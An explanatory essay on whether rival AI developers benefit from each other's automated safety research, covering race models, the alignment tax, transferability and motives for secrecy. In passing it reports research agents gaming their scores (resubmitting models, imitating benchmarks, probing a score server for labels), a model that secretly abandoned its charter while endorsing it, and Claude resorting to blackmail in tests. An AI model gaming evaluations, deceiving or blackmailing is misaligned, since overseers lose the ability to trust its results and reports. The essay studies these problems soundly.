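# Spillovers of shared AI-generated safety research across rival AI developers

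## Safety research, alignment taxes and races between AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies and state programmes that build the most capable AI systems. They also research how to make those systems safe. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do part of this research. One developer's safety research can benefit rivals that did not pay for it, and economists call this benefit a spillover.

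In a project with the developer Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to look for ways to reduce deception in models (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, August 2026). They defined deception as a model stating under pressure something it privately knows to be false. The agents proposed training methods, tested them on a small open model and kept improving the ones that scored best. The winning method made the model more honest, still worked on a model 4.5 times the size, and passed a check on general ability. The team released its code.

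A developer that finds a way to train more honest models can publish the method, which lets rivals use it without paying for the research, or keep it secret and sell a more trustworthy product. But if it keeps the method secret, a rival's deceptive model might one day cause a catastrophe that harms the developer along with everyone else.

The method is a safety result, which means a method, dataset, test, tool or finding that lowers the risk from an AI system. A capability advance is a method or finding that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to build. In automated safety research, agents propose, run and assess the experiments. They did so here, though people still chose the benchmarks and wrote the rules.

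### The alignment tax

Developers usually give up some performance, time or money to make an AI system safe. This loss, compared with building the system without regard to safety, is called the alignment tax. The Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a site for safety researchers, describes the two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version. With the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys all of its performance, so the only choice is between an unsafe system and none. According to the entry, real systems will probably fall somewhere in between.

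*SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way of training reasoning models to be safe, defines the alignment tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the original model. If a model solves 80 of 100 reasoning problems before safety training and 76 afterwards, the tax is four points. If a rival then publishes a method that gives the same protection but leaves the score at 79, a developer that adopts it reduces the tax to one point. The tax can also be measured in money. If the safer model needs 10 percent more computing per question to get back to 80, it costs about 10 percent more to run.

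The figure depends on the tests used. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. That check could miss a small loss, or a large loss in a skill nobody measured.

The safety researcher Paul Christiano, cited in the Alignment Forum entry, distinguishes between developers being willing to accept the alignment tax and researchers reducing it. Shared safety results reduce the tax, but whether a developer accepts what remains depends a good deal on its competitors.

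### Why racing developers cut safety

Economists study that pressure with race models. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) set out a typical one in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Developers simultaneously choose how much computing power to buy and how to divide it between safety and performance. A developer's chance of winning the prize equals its share of total performance, so one with 60 units against a rival's 40 has a 60 percent chance of winning. Whether a disaster happens depends on safety. A disaster cancels the prize and imposes a loss on every developer, including those who were careful.

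Game theorists predict what players will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for all the players.

These models descend from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016), in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, while disaster is worth 0 to everybody. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it finds losing as bad as a disaster.

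Take the version in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, and since each of the *n* equal teams wins one time in *n*, that cost is *ε*/*n*. Trimming pays until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

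*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

with full safety wherever the formula gives 1 or more.

With three teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1.5, the model gives a safety level *s* of 0.5. The race is then equally likely to end in success or disaster, and each team's expected payoff is about 0.17. If all three teams kept to full safety, each would win a third of the time, with no disaster, for an expected payoff of 0.33. But a team that then dropped to *s* = 0.9 would win about 40 percent of the time and raise its expected payoff to 0.36. The others would respond by cutting safety too, until it fell back to 0.5. Adding a fourth team would lower *s* to 0.375. Halving the enmity among the original three would restore full safety.

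The result changes when the teams can see one another's capabilities. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses this version to study a pledge by developers to give away extreme profits. The leader's safety now equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3. Anything that helps the second team catch up therefore makes the leader less careful, and research shared between developers could have this effect.

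Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that being first may not be worth much, because latecomers can use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also doubt that the race between AI developers has a finishing line, as developers may keep trying to stay ahead of each other. They think developers would still feel pressure to hurry in an endless race, provided that being first brings at least a moderate advantage and no developer has an entrenched lead.

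Newer models let the race unfold over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can speed up or pause at any moment. If the risk of disaster is low, they race. If it is high enough, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, but it is still an equilibrium for the leader to pause until safety or its rival catches up. Self-interest can therefore produce restraint, at least between two firms that see each other's progress. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, a developer that speeds up gets the full benefit of its better odds of winning but bears only part of the hazard it adds (the rate at which a catastrophe occurs). In an illustrative scenario, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that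 surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared rule on research spending would stretch that to 69 months.

None of these models was built to study shared safety research. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team gives up a point of speed for each point of safety, whatever anyone has discovered, so the alignment tax never falls. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety improves at the same fixed rate for both firms, and neither gives up anything for it. Gan's developers do accumulate safety knowledge, but the model fixes their effort in advance. No developer in these models has to decide how much safety research to do when its rivals may publish theirs.

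### Public goods and spillovers

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that it is hard to stop others from using. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give a stable climate as an example. Ocean fish are not a public good, because one fleet's catch leaves less for the next. An academic journal is not one either, because the publisher can shut out people who do not subscribe, even though any number of people can read it.

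A low risk of AI catastrophe is a public good, since nobody can keep the benefit to themselves. A safety result, such as a training method, becomes a public good when its owner publishes it. Any number of developers can use the method without depleting it, but the owner can exclude them by keeping it secret. Blomquist and colleagues expect markets to supply too little safety, because a company pays the whole cost of its safety work and captures only part of the benefit, and because each company may be tempted to free-ride by spending less and relying on others' work.

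In *The Importance of "Spillovers" in the Policy Mission*, the economist Jaffe describes how knowledge spreads from one firm to another. Inventors sometimes share it deliberately, as in a scientific paper, and competitors sometimes learn it by taking a product apart. When a firm abandons a line of research, others can also learn that it isn't worth pursuing. Knowledge that is never built into a product tends to spread late and only a little.

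Jaffe adds that a spillover reduces the inventor's own profit when the beneficiary is a competitor. Shared safety results can have the same effect if customers pay for trustworthy models. But they also make the rival less likely to cause a disaster that would harm the inventor too, a benefit that ordinary industrial research mostly lacks.

### What the spillover rate measures

People who ask whether safety research spreads may be asking whether a result found on one developer's models works on another's (transferability), whether its owner will release it, or whether a rival that has it will make the effort to use it.

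The spillover rate, written *θ*, combines the answers. It is the fraction of one developer's research that works for a rival as if the rival had done it:

*θ* = share released × share of that which the rival uses × share of the benefit that survives the move.

If a developer releases half of its safety research, a rival uses half of what is released, and the methods keep 80 percent of their effect on the rival's models, *θ* is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. A developer's effective safety knowledge, *S*, is its own research plus the share *θ* of its rivals' research that reaches it and works on its models. If a developer and its two rivals each have 10 units of research, *S* is 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14.

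The order of the steps matters because each share must be calculated only from the results that passed the previous step. Suppose a developer has two equally valuable results, one that works on any developer's models and one that works only on its own. It publishes the second and keeps the first private. Half of its results transfer and half are public, so multiplying these shares gives a spillover of a quarter, but the actual spillover is zero because the published result doesn't work on rivals' models.

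Releasing a real result in full does little for a rival if the method does not work on the rival's models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment whose code is public, but the best method, found on small open models, brought no statistically significant gain on one of the company's production models.

The alignment tax affects whether a rival uses shared safety research. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI in the training data shapes a model's behaviour, argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to add to their existing training and barely reduces general ability. This is a judgement about incentives rather than a measured adoption rate, but it fits the race models, because a developer that fears falling behind will not adopt a free method that lowers its model's scores by four points.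 The rival also needs staff or AI agents who can make the method work in its own systems, an in-house skill that economists call absorptive capacity.

### Cheap results

Automation can lower the cost of safety research and increase its output. Chen and colleagues spent about $4 an hour on model use for each agent, compared with $150 an hour for human researchers, and their agents produced 1,601 methods. Running five agents for 48 hours costs less than $1,000, excluding the cost of the chips that train the models. If *θ* stays the same and developers produce ten times as many safety results, ten times as much reaches their rivals.

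But the rival can run agents too. If a search costs $1,000 and takes two days, a published method saves the rival at most about that much money and time. The rival's agents may well find the same method. In work on sycophancy, a model's habit of caving in to the user's opinion, 98 percent of the methods that the agents proposed were versions of one approach from the existing literature. These agents all ran on the same model and read the same survey of past work, so another developer's agents might propose different methods. If they don't, the rival would learn nothing new even at a spillover rate of 1. A rival that searches on its own models also doesn't need a method to transfer from another developer's models.

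Anthropic suggests that the bottleneck in safety research could move from having ideas to evaluating them. The agents in the deception case needed several good benchmarks as targets, and their methods did not generalize when they had only one. If that pattern lasts, the most valuable thing one developer can give another may be a reliable test, which the other's agents can use to search for a fix that suits its own models.

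## Which automated safety results work at another developer

Transferability, the last factor in the spillover rate, depends mostly on how much access to the model a safety result requires. A test that sends messages and reads the replies requires very little, but using a finding about one model's internal workings may require access that no rival would give.

### How far different results travel

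Testing tools are the easiest results to reuse at another developer. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, one model plays a user who tries to draw out bad behaviour over several turns, and a judge model then scores the conversation. Petri can test any model that can hold a conversation. Chen and colleagues ran it on models from six other developers, and de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, used a version of it to measure self-preservation in a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family. But a test can be too easy or too hard for another model. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 5 and 90 percent on it, and a benchmark that suits a small open model may be useless to a frontier developer.

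Any developer can copy a training method, but its effect depends on the rest of the model's training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested a prominent method, alignment midtraining, on open models from Google and the Chinese developer Z.ai. The method trains a model on many documents about how it should behave, before it learns to act as an assistant. Here the documents described dispatchers of trading ships who follow an egalitarian charter instead of maximising profit. The models then learned the dispatcher's job from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the Z.ai model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter reduced this to 13 percent.

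Two developers could follow the same recipe and get opposite behaviour because 2 percent of their later training data differed. Frontier developers keep most of that data private, and Baines and colleagues warn that their set-up may not match what those companies do.

Datasets are easy to copy, but training on text written by one model can make another less accurate. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a Qwen model to show concern for animal welfare, using answers that explained the reasons for it. In one version GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote the final explanations, and in the other the Qwen model rewrote them itself. The GPT-4.1 text produced more concern for animals but lowered the model's accuracy more on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Text by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered accuracy, while text by a larger Qwen model did about as little harm as the trained model's own. The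 harm seems to depend on how closely the text resembles the trained model's own writing. A rival that trains on a shared safety dataset may therefore lose accuracy when the dataset's owner did not.

In a related experiment on a larger Qwen model, mixing in ordinary questions that the model had answered itself recovered most of the lost accuracy. A developer can also avoid this problem by sharing the prompts and code and letting each recipient's model write its own answers. About 74 percent of the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed already use the target model's own outputs.

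Findings about a model's internals are the hardest to transfer to another developer's models. A model turns text into a long list of numbers, its hidden state. Researchers can look for a direction in those numbers that reveals, for example, whether a statement is true (a probe), or push the numbers along a direction to change what the model does (steering). In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) transferred probes and steering directions between models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. They ran neutral text through two models and fitted a linear map from one model's hidden states to the other's. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. Steering directions kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, although most of those comparisons were inconclusive by criteria the researchers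 had set beforehand.

The map requires hidden states from both models, which rivals are unlikely to exchange. But Sadeghi and Becker compute each model's probe directly from labelled texts, so if a developer publishes its labelled texts, rivals can build probes for their own models without the map. Sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many separate features, do not transfer without extra training, according to *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025).

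### The weak-to-strong experiment

An Anthropic experiment from April 2026 shows that an automated result can work very well in one setting and fail in another. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels even though some are wrong. The aim is for the strong model to perform as well as it would if all the labels were correct. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are.

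The score is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score).

If a weak model gets 60 percent of the answers right, a strong model trained on its labels gets 75 percent, and the same strong model trained on correct labels would get 80 percent, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/20, or 0.75.

The teacher and student were Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 hours of agent time. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, posted its findings to a shared forum and sent its predictions to a server that returned a score. The work cost about $18,000 in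 computing and model use, and the team released the code and data.

The researchers next applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, allowing changes only to the settings. Anthropic reports that the best one scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, which was still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the model worse on code. It relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

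### The failed transfer to Claude Sonnet 4

All of that work used the same pair of small models. The team then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using Anthropic's own training systems. The method produced a gain of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a different method, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models.

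The method prompts the untrained strong model to choose the better of two replies, using several wordings of the question and both orders of the replies. The gap between the probabilities of the two answers shows how sure the model is. The method also estimates when the weak teacher tends to make mistakes. It uses both estimates to correct the teacher's labels, trains the strong model on the corrected labels, and repeats the cycle once. The method failed on Anthropic's production data partly because the strong model's preferences were too faint to correct the labels.

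Wen and colleagues suspect that they were partly at fault, because they asked the model only for a single letter, A or B, and letting it reason first might have produced a clearer preference. This was also one attempt with one method, which is little evidence of how often transfers fail. But it took place inside a single company, where the people who ran the agents could also work on the production model, whereas a rival would have only the published code and its own staff's skill. The team's broader explanation is that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work on, so a method will transfer only if those features are also present in the new setting.

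### Ten failures and five developers' models

The study by Chen and colleagues four months later was partly a response to this weakness. The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and the score was a geometric mean, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero. Each problem also had one benchmark hidden from the agents.

They covered ten alignment failures and chose a target model for each that still had plenty of room to improve. They used a Google model for deception, a Microsoft model for jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests) and privacy violations, and a Meta model for power seeking and hallucination. They used a Qwen model for sycophancy, reward hacking and prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. For social bias and concealing uncertainty, they used a model from the non-profit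 Allen Institute for AI.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further tests also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 ideas on seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 trajectories, or 2.4 percent, and the team excluded those trajectories. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score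 by chance.

The study shows that one developer's agents can find fixes for other developers' models, at least small open ones. In larger trials, teams of agents also reduced all ten failures together in a 32-billion-parameter model from Z.ai and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In another larger trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. They closed 65 percent of the gap, while the version Anthropic released closed 72 percent.

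In all of these trials, though, the agents started a new search on the model they were trying to fix. Chen and colleagues do not report taking a finished method from one developer's model to another's. They identify the larger test models only by relative size, and a method that still works on a larger model might not work on another developer's. Trying ten winning methods on four other models would take 40 half-hour training runs, or 20 hours on one GPU, plus the time for testing. The code is public, so anyone could try this, though some of those models might show too little of a given failure for a gain to be visible.

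So far, there is better evidence for sharing the agents' search process than for sharing its results. Anthropic released the agents' whole working environment so that other developers could use it on their own models.

A rival that adopts one of the finished methods may also find drawbacks that the original tests missed. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed because the check reliably detects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The researchers also did not test whether the gains last through heavy training on other tasks. De la Fuente and Conmy found that further harmless training could remove a safety-trained model's safety behaviour while leaving its general ability intact.

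### Errors that spread with the results

A method that transfers perfectly can also carry a mistake with it. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute argue that automated safety research could convince a developer that a dangerous model is safe, even if the agents doing it are not trying to deceive anyone.

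Nobody can safely put an advanced model in a position to do great harm and watch what happens, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge how well it indicates the real danger. People make systematic errors in these judgements. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to produce work that looks right to human reviewers, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is taking a test.

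These errors are likely to be correlated, because copies of an agent share the same weights and training data. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe. Together the papers make a strong case if they are independent, but if they all rest on the same theory of how models behave, an error in that theory undermines all ten. The problem grows when agents design the measures of safety themselves, since a flaw in a measure affects all the research that uses it.

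In alignment, the first clear sign of such a mistake might be a dangerous model already in use, whereas later work exposes such mistakes in most sciences.

The argument is mainly about work that is hard to judge, whereas Anthropic chose problems with a clear score. Even so, the agents in the weak-to-strong experiment found shortcuts that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. The usual way to catch such shortcuts is to test on data chosen to differ from the training data, but Wen and colleagues report that methods exploiting these patterns in the mathematics and coding data did well on that test too.

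Bowkis and colleagues consider a single research programme, but publishing results can spread the problem to the whole field. Suppose five developers each use a different safety method, and each method has an independent 10 percent chance of a hidden flaw. The chance that at least one method is flawed is 41 percent, while the chance that all five are is 1 in 100,000. If all five developers use the same method, both chances are 10 percent.

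Whether that is better or worse depends on how a catastrophe would happen. If one developer's failure is enough to cause it, sharing cuts the risk from 41 to 10 percent. If developers with sound systems could contain another's failure, sharing is dangerous because it leaves a 10 percent chance that nobody has a sound system.

The five methods might not be independent even without publication. Developers whose agents read the same papers and run on similar models could make the same mistake separately, in which case publication adds less correlation than the example implies.

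### Whether more users mean more checks

A published method probably gets more scrutiny than a secret one, because each new user has a reason to look for flaws and may notice one that other teams missed.

There is some evidence that researchers can find weaknesses in safety methods that others invented. De la Fuente and Conmy tested the general ability of models that another group had trained with Model-Spec Midtraining and published without reporting such tests. They found that the models had become less capable and worked out how to prevent most of the damage. Baines and colleagues, who had no part in inventing alignment midtraining, varied conditions that earlier studies had held fixed and found that the method is sensitive to small amounts of conflicting data.

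Extra checks help only if they differ. If each check has a 30 percent chance of catching a flaw, five independent checks would all miss it about 17 percent of the time, whereas five copies of the same check would miss it 70 percent of the time. In the experiment of Baines and colleagues, the model that had switched to chasing profit still discussed and endorsed the charter in ordinary conversation about as much as the model that followed it, so any number of developers could have chatted with it and found nothing wrong. Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both the auditor and the judge in their Petri tests. If every developer copied that arrangement, they would all miss the same flaws.

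The reply is therefore strongest for methods released with code and trained models, because outsiders can test these in ways the inventors did not think of. It is weaker for frontier systems, because outsiders cannot repeat training whose details are secret, and everyone working on smaller models may miss a flaw that appears only in the most capable ones.

### Finding a method and validating it

A shared method is less useful to a rival whose own agents would soon find it, and separate teams of agents do seem to choose the same methods. *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post from the research group Arcadia Impact, describes asking a team of agents for evidence that Claude's opinions about AI safety were spreading to the researchers who use it. The group later repeated the exercise with a different Claude model. Both teams examined the same software for testing AI systems, calculated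 how much of its code Claude had contributed, and made that their main evidence, though nobody had suggested it. But both models came from Anthropic, which may explain the agreement.

The evidence is less clear on whether outside ideas improve the search. In the weak-to-strong experiment, each of the nine agents began with a different vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools. Without the suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and their PGR was a little under three times the human baseline, well short of the 0.97 reached with them. But Chen and colleagues found that agents that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction, and that giving five agents different ideas widened the search only for the first 20 or so methods.

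In two other searches, a judge rejected unoriginal proposals. The resulting method was much safer than the usual one on power seeking but less safe on sycophancy. So agents left to themselves overlook some good methods, and a rival that published one would be giving away something valuable.

Rediscovery also gets more expensive as models grow. In the searches on small models, 150 half-hour training runs take about 75 GPU-hours. Each search on the two larger open models used twelve agents with eight GPUs each for seven days, or 16,128 GPU-hours. At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, the small-model runs cost about $225 and each larger search about $48,000, though the larger searches covered all ten failures together.

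After finding a method, a developer still has to establish that it works on its own models, does not damage other abilities and has no hidden flaw. Agents have made this harder in one respect, because they produce so much to check. Each Arcadia Impact run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. The researcher in charge of one run thought it had gone well. The group learned only by questioning the agents about their goals that one had used more than ten submissions to enter near-copies of the same work and take advantage of a noisy score. Wen and colleagues, however, say that checking their agents' methods took far less effort than inventing them would have, though they expect this to change as the methods become harder to understand.

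The saving from a shared result can be written as

saving = *F* + *r* × *V*,

where *F* is the cost of finding the method, *V* is the cost of validating it from scratch, and *r* is the fraction of the validation that the other developer's evidence makes unnecessary. If *F* is $1,000, *V* is $50,000 and *r* is 0.2, sharing saves $11,000, and $10,000 of that comes from validation. Even if agents made the search free, the result would keep most of its value.

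The fraction *r* is unlikely to get close to 1, because each developer must repeat many of the tests on its own models. It will be higher if the owner shares its tests and failures along with the method. For example, if the owner reports that a method breaks down when 2 percent of the later data conflicts with it, every user knows what to look for. Wen and colleagues point out that agents record their failed attempts automatically, whereas human researchers usually publish only what worked.

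Good tests also help with the search. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise against a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2 percent of the gap on a related benchmark that the agents had not seen, and made the model worse on a second one. A rival with only the first benchmark would have greatly overestimated what its agents had achieved.

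Publishing a test can spoil it, unlike publishing a method. Ten of the cheating trajectories in Chen and colleagues' study involved training data built to imitate a benchmark. Keeping the answers on a private server does not fully protect a test. In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents worked out some of the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. A developer with a reliable hidden test may therefore have more reason to guard it than to guard a training method that a rival's agents could find in two days.

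## Why a developer might publish safety results but keep capability advances secret

A developer may want to guard some safety results, such as a hidden test. But there is a simple economic argument that developers gain by giving most safety results away, even to rivals, while keeping capability advances secret. The argument depends on two differences between a model that performs badly and one that behaves dangerously.

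One reason is that customers can more easily tell which developers' models lack a capability than which are unsafe. If a model cannot solve a client's problem, a rival developer can show that its own model can, and the client switches. If a model blackmails a client, a rival will struggle to show that its own model never would, because such failures are rare, and the client may lose faith in AI altogether.

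The other difference is recoverability. A client who gets a poor answer can try another model, but switching suppliers does not undo a catastrophe.

Suppose a rival loses 100 customers because its model failed. If the model wasn't capable enough, 60 of them might move to the developer. If the model did something dangerous, perhaps only 10 would move, while 30 of the developer's own customers would stop using AI. The developer gains 60 customers from the capability failure but loses 20 overall from the safety failure, so it should share the safety fix and keep the capability fix secret.

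### Whether customers can compare safety

The attribution premise is most plausible for rare failures. Suppose one model does something seriously harmful once in a million conversations and another does so once in two million. A buyer who tries 10,000 conversations with each has about a 98.5 percent chance of seeing no failures. By contrast, if one model solves 80 percent of the buyer's problems and the other solves 60 percent, testing both on 100 problems will usually show which is better.

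Askell and colleagues similarly compare AI with aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect. If customers wait to see which products fail, they and everyone else are exposed to the failures, some of which may be irreversible. Developers may not know how safe their own models are either.

But many of the failures that safety researchers study are much more common than one in a million, and standard tests can reveal them. Anyone can run Petri on several developers' models and compare the scores. The premise therefore holds for failures that are rare or that tests cannot trigger, and it weakens as tests improve.

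### Whether one failure hurts every developer

Some experimental evidence suggests that people blame AI in general for what one system does. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) asked 720 people to read about an assistant at work. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. Readers of this version thought worse of chatbot assistants in general if they were told the assistant was a chatbot, and worse of human assistants if they were told it was human.

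In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and every participant rated both AIs and humans as groups. The AI's misconduct still lowered opinions of AIs in general, but the human's did not affect opinions of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues also cite 13 experiments on government welfare programmes, in which an AI's mistake damaged trust in other AIs more than a human's mistake damaged trust in other humans.

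These experiments measured moral judgements and trust, not whether customers who read about one company's dangerous model would stop buying from its competitor. A business that depends on AI may find it easier to switch suppliers than to stop using AI. If so, a safety failure at one company would bring customers to its competitor, just as a capability failure does.

An accident at one developer could hurt its rivals even if customers kept trusting them, because governments could respond with new rules that bind every developer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, quotes an anonymous expert who expects developers to want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island" because of the public and regulatory backlash. Three Mile Island was a nuclear accident in Pennsylvania in 1979.

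Fortune (2026) reports that airlines kept mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work out of their advertisements because each might make people think of a crash. Pan Am nevertheless ran a campaign in the 1980s to reassure passengers about its security. According to an aviation security expert, the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am plane over Lockerbie, which killed 270 people, led the whole industry to stop using the word "safe". Airlines evidently thought that fear of flying would hurt them all, but they responded by avoiding the subject. This suggests that an industry with a shared reputation may share its fixes privately and say as little as possible about its problems in public.

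### Safety work that customers notice

One objection is that much safety research improves the product in ways customers can see. An example is calibrating refusals, which means training a model to refuse dangerous requests but not harmless ones. When a model refuses a harmless question, it is no more useful to an ordinary customer than a model that is unable to answer. A developer can easily show customers its own model answering a harmless question that a rival's model refuses. If this is the main use of safety research, developers have the same reason to keep it secret as they do for capability research.

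Safety research may have moved on from older problems such as excessive refusal, which was not among the ten failures that Chen and colleagues gave their agents. But several of the ten also matter to paying customers. A law firm will notice if a model invents cases, and a software company will notice if an agent cheats on its tests instead of fixing the code. A bank that lets an agent read its email will want to know whether instructions hidden in a message can take control of the agent.

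The objection therefore still applies in a broader form. A developer's incentive to keep an improvement secret depends on whether customers can see it, and some safety improvements are as visible as any gain in capability. Customers are less likely to notice when a method reduces power seeking or rare deception, so the argument for sharing is strongest for such methods.

### Who pays to prevent a catastrophe

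The recoverability premise holds for catastrophes, but few safety failures are catastrophic. A customer who is insulted by a chatbot can switch to a different chatbot, just as they could after getting a poor answer.

Customers have little reason to pay for preventing real catastrophes. A commenter on the 2025 essay *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that a client bears only a tiny share of the extra risk its choice of supplier creates for humanity. Hardly anyone would choose a model because it carried "10% less existential risk". A developer would therefore lose few sales by sharing a method that prevents only catastrophes, but it would not win many by inventing the method either.

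The remaining reason to share safety results is the developer's own interest in avoiding the disaster. Askell and colleagues note that a company cannot pay out more than it has, so it may give too little weight to losses beyond that amount. The people who run the company might still care, because they would suffer too. But sharing protects them only if the rival uses the method, and it may not if the alignment tax is high.

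The motive also weakens when several developers could publish equally good methods, because each might free-ride on the others.

### Commercial motives for withholding

*On closed-door AI safety research* describes several reasons a developer might instead hold back important safety research for commercial advantage, which it calls safety hoarding.

A developer might want to be known as the only safe one, especially among corporate customers. A Fortune profile says Anthropic has established itself as "the AI company for business" and has a section headed "Safety leads to sales". Such a company might not want to help its competitors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models competing firms that use AI and pay for the accidents it causes. In the model, each firm earns more when its rivals' costs are higher, so it would earn less if it taught them to avoid accidents.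 The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes.

But a developer needs to publish something if customers are to believe that it is safe. It can try to convince them by announcing a good result while withholding the details others would need to reproduce it.

Secret research could also become more valuable when the law changes. If a government required all models to resist hidden instructions, a developer that already had a reliable method could comply immediately while its rivals were still looking for one. A developer might also delay an announcement until the public cares more about safety and will give it more credit. A weakness of this plan, according to the essay, is that others may find the same result in the meantime.

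A developer might withhold a safety method that it finds too expensive to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the developer doesn't use it. Withholding a method for this reason could be especially harmful, because a rival or a university might have found a cheaper version if the method had been published.

The last commercial motive is to avoid embarrassment. A former policy researcher at OpenAI told the essay's author that problems are much harder to publish without solutions. Steven Adler, who also used to work there, reported pushback on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that the company publishes most of its research on such risks, but that his own freedom might not be typical. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) predicts that developers will be reluctant to release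 stress-test results that show their safeguards are weak.

A dangerous failure in public may damage trust in every developer, but when a developer reports a flaw in its own model, the news coverage is about that developer, even if every other model has the same flaw. Anthropic, for example, was criticised after it voluntarily disclosed that Claude could resort to blackmail. One commenter on the essay complained that news articles had then vilified Claude. Another replied that Anthropic had seemed to present Claude's conduct as a desired feature. The company's own report on the model, however, had called some of its behaviour concerning.

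A developer can reduce this penalty by testing its rivals' models alongside its own to show that the flaw is common, or by publishing the flaw and the fix together. Both options favour results that come with a solution, so unsolved problems are the findings most likely to stay secret, even though other researchers may most need to know about them.

### Legitimate secrecy and the cost of writing up

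Some secrecy protects the public. If a developer finds a way around the safeguards of a model that millions of people use, publishing the details would help criminals. Some safety results would also help rivals build more capable systems. According to the essay, preliminary findings can also cause false alarms, and text about AI systems misbehaving may teach future models to misbehave if it gets into their training data.

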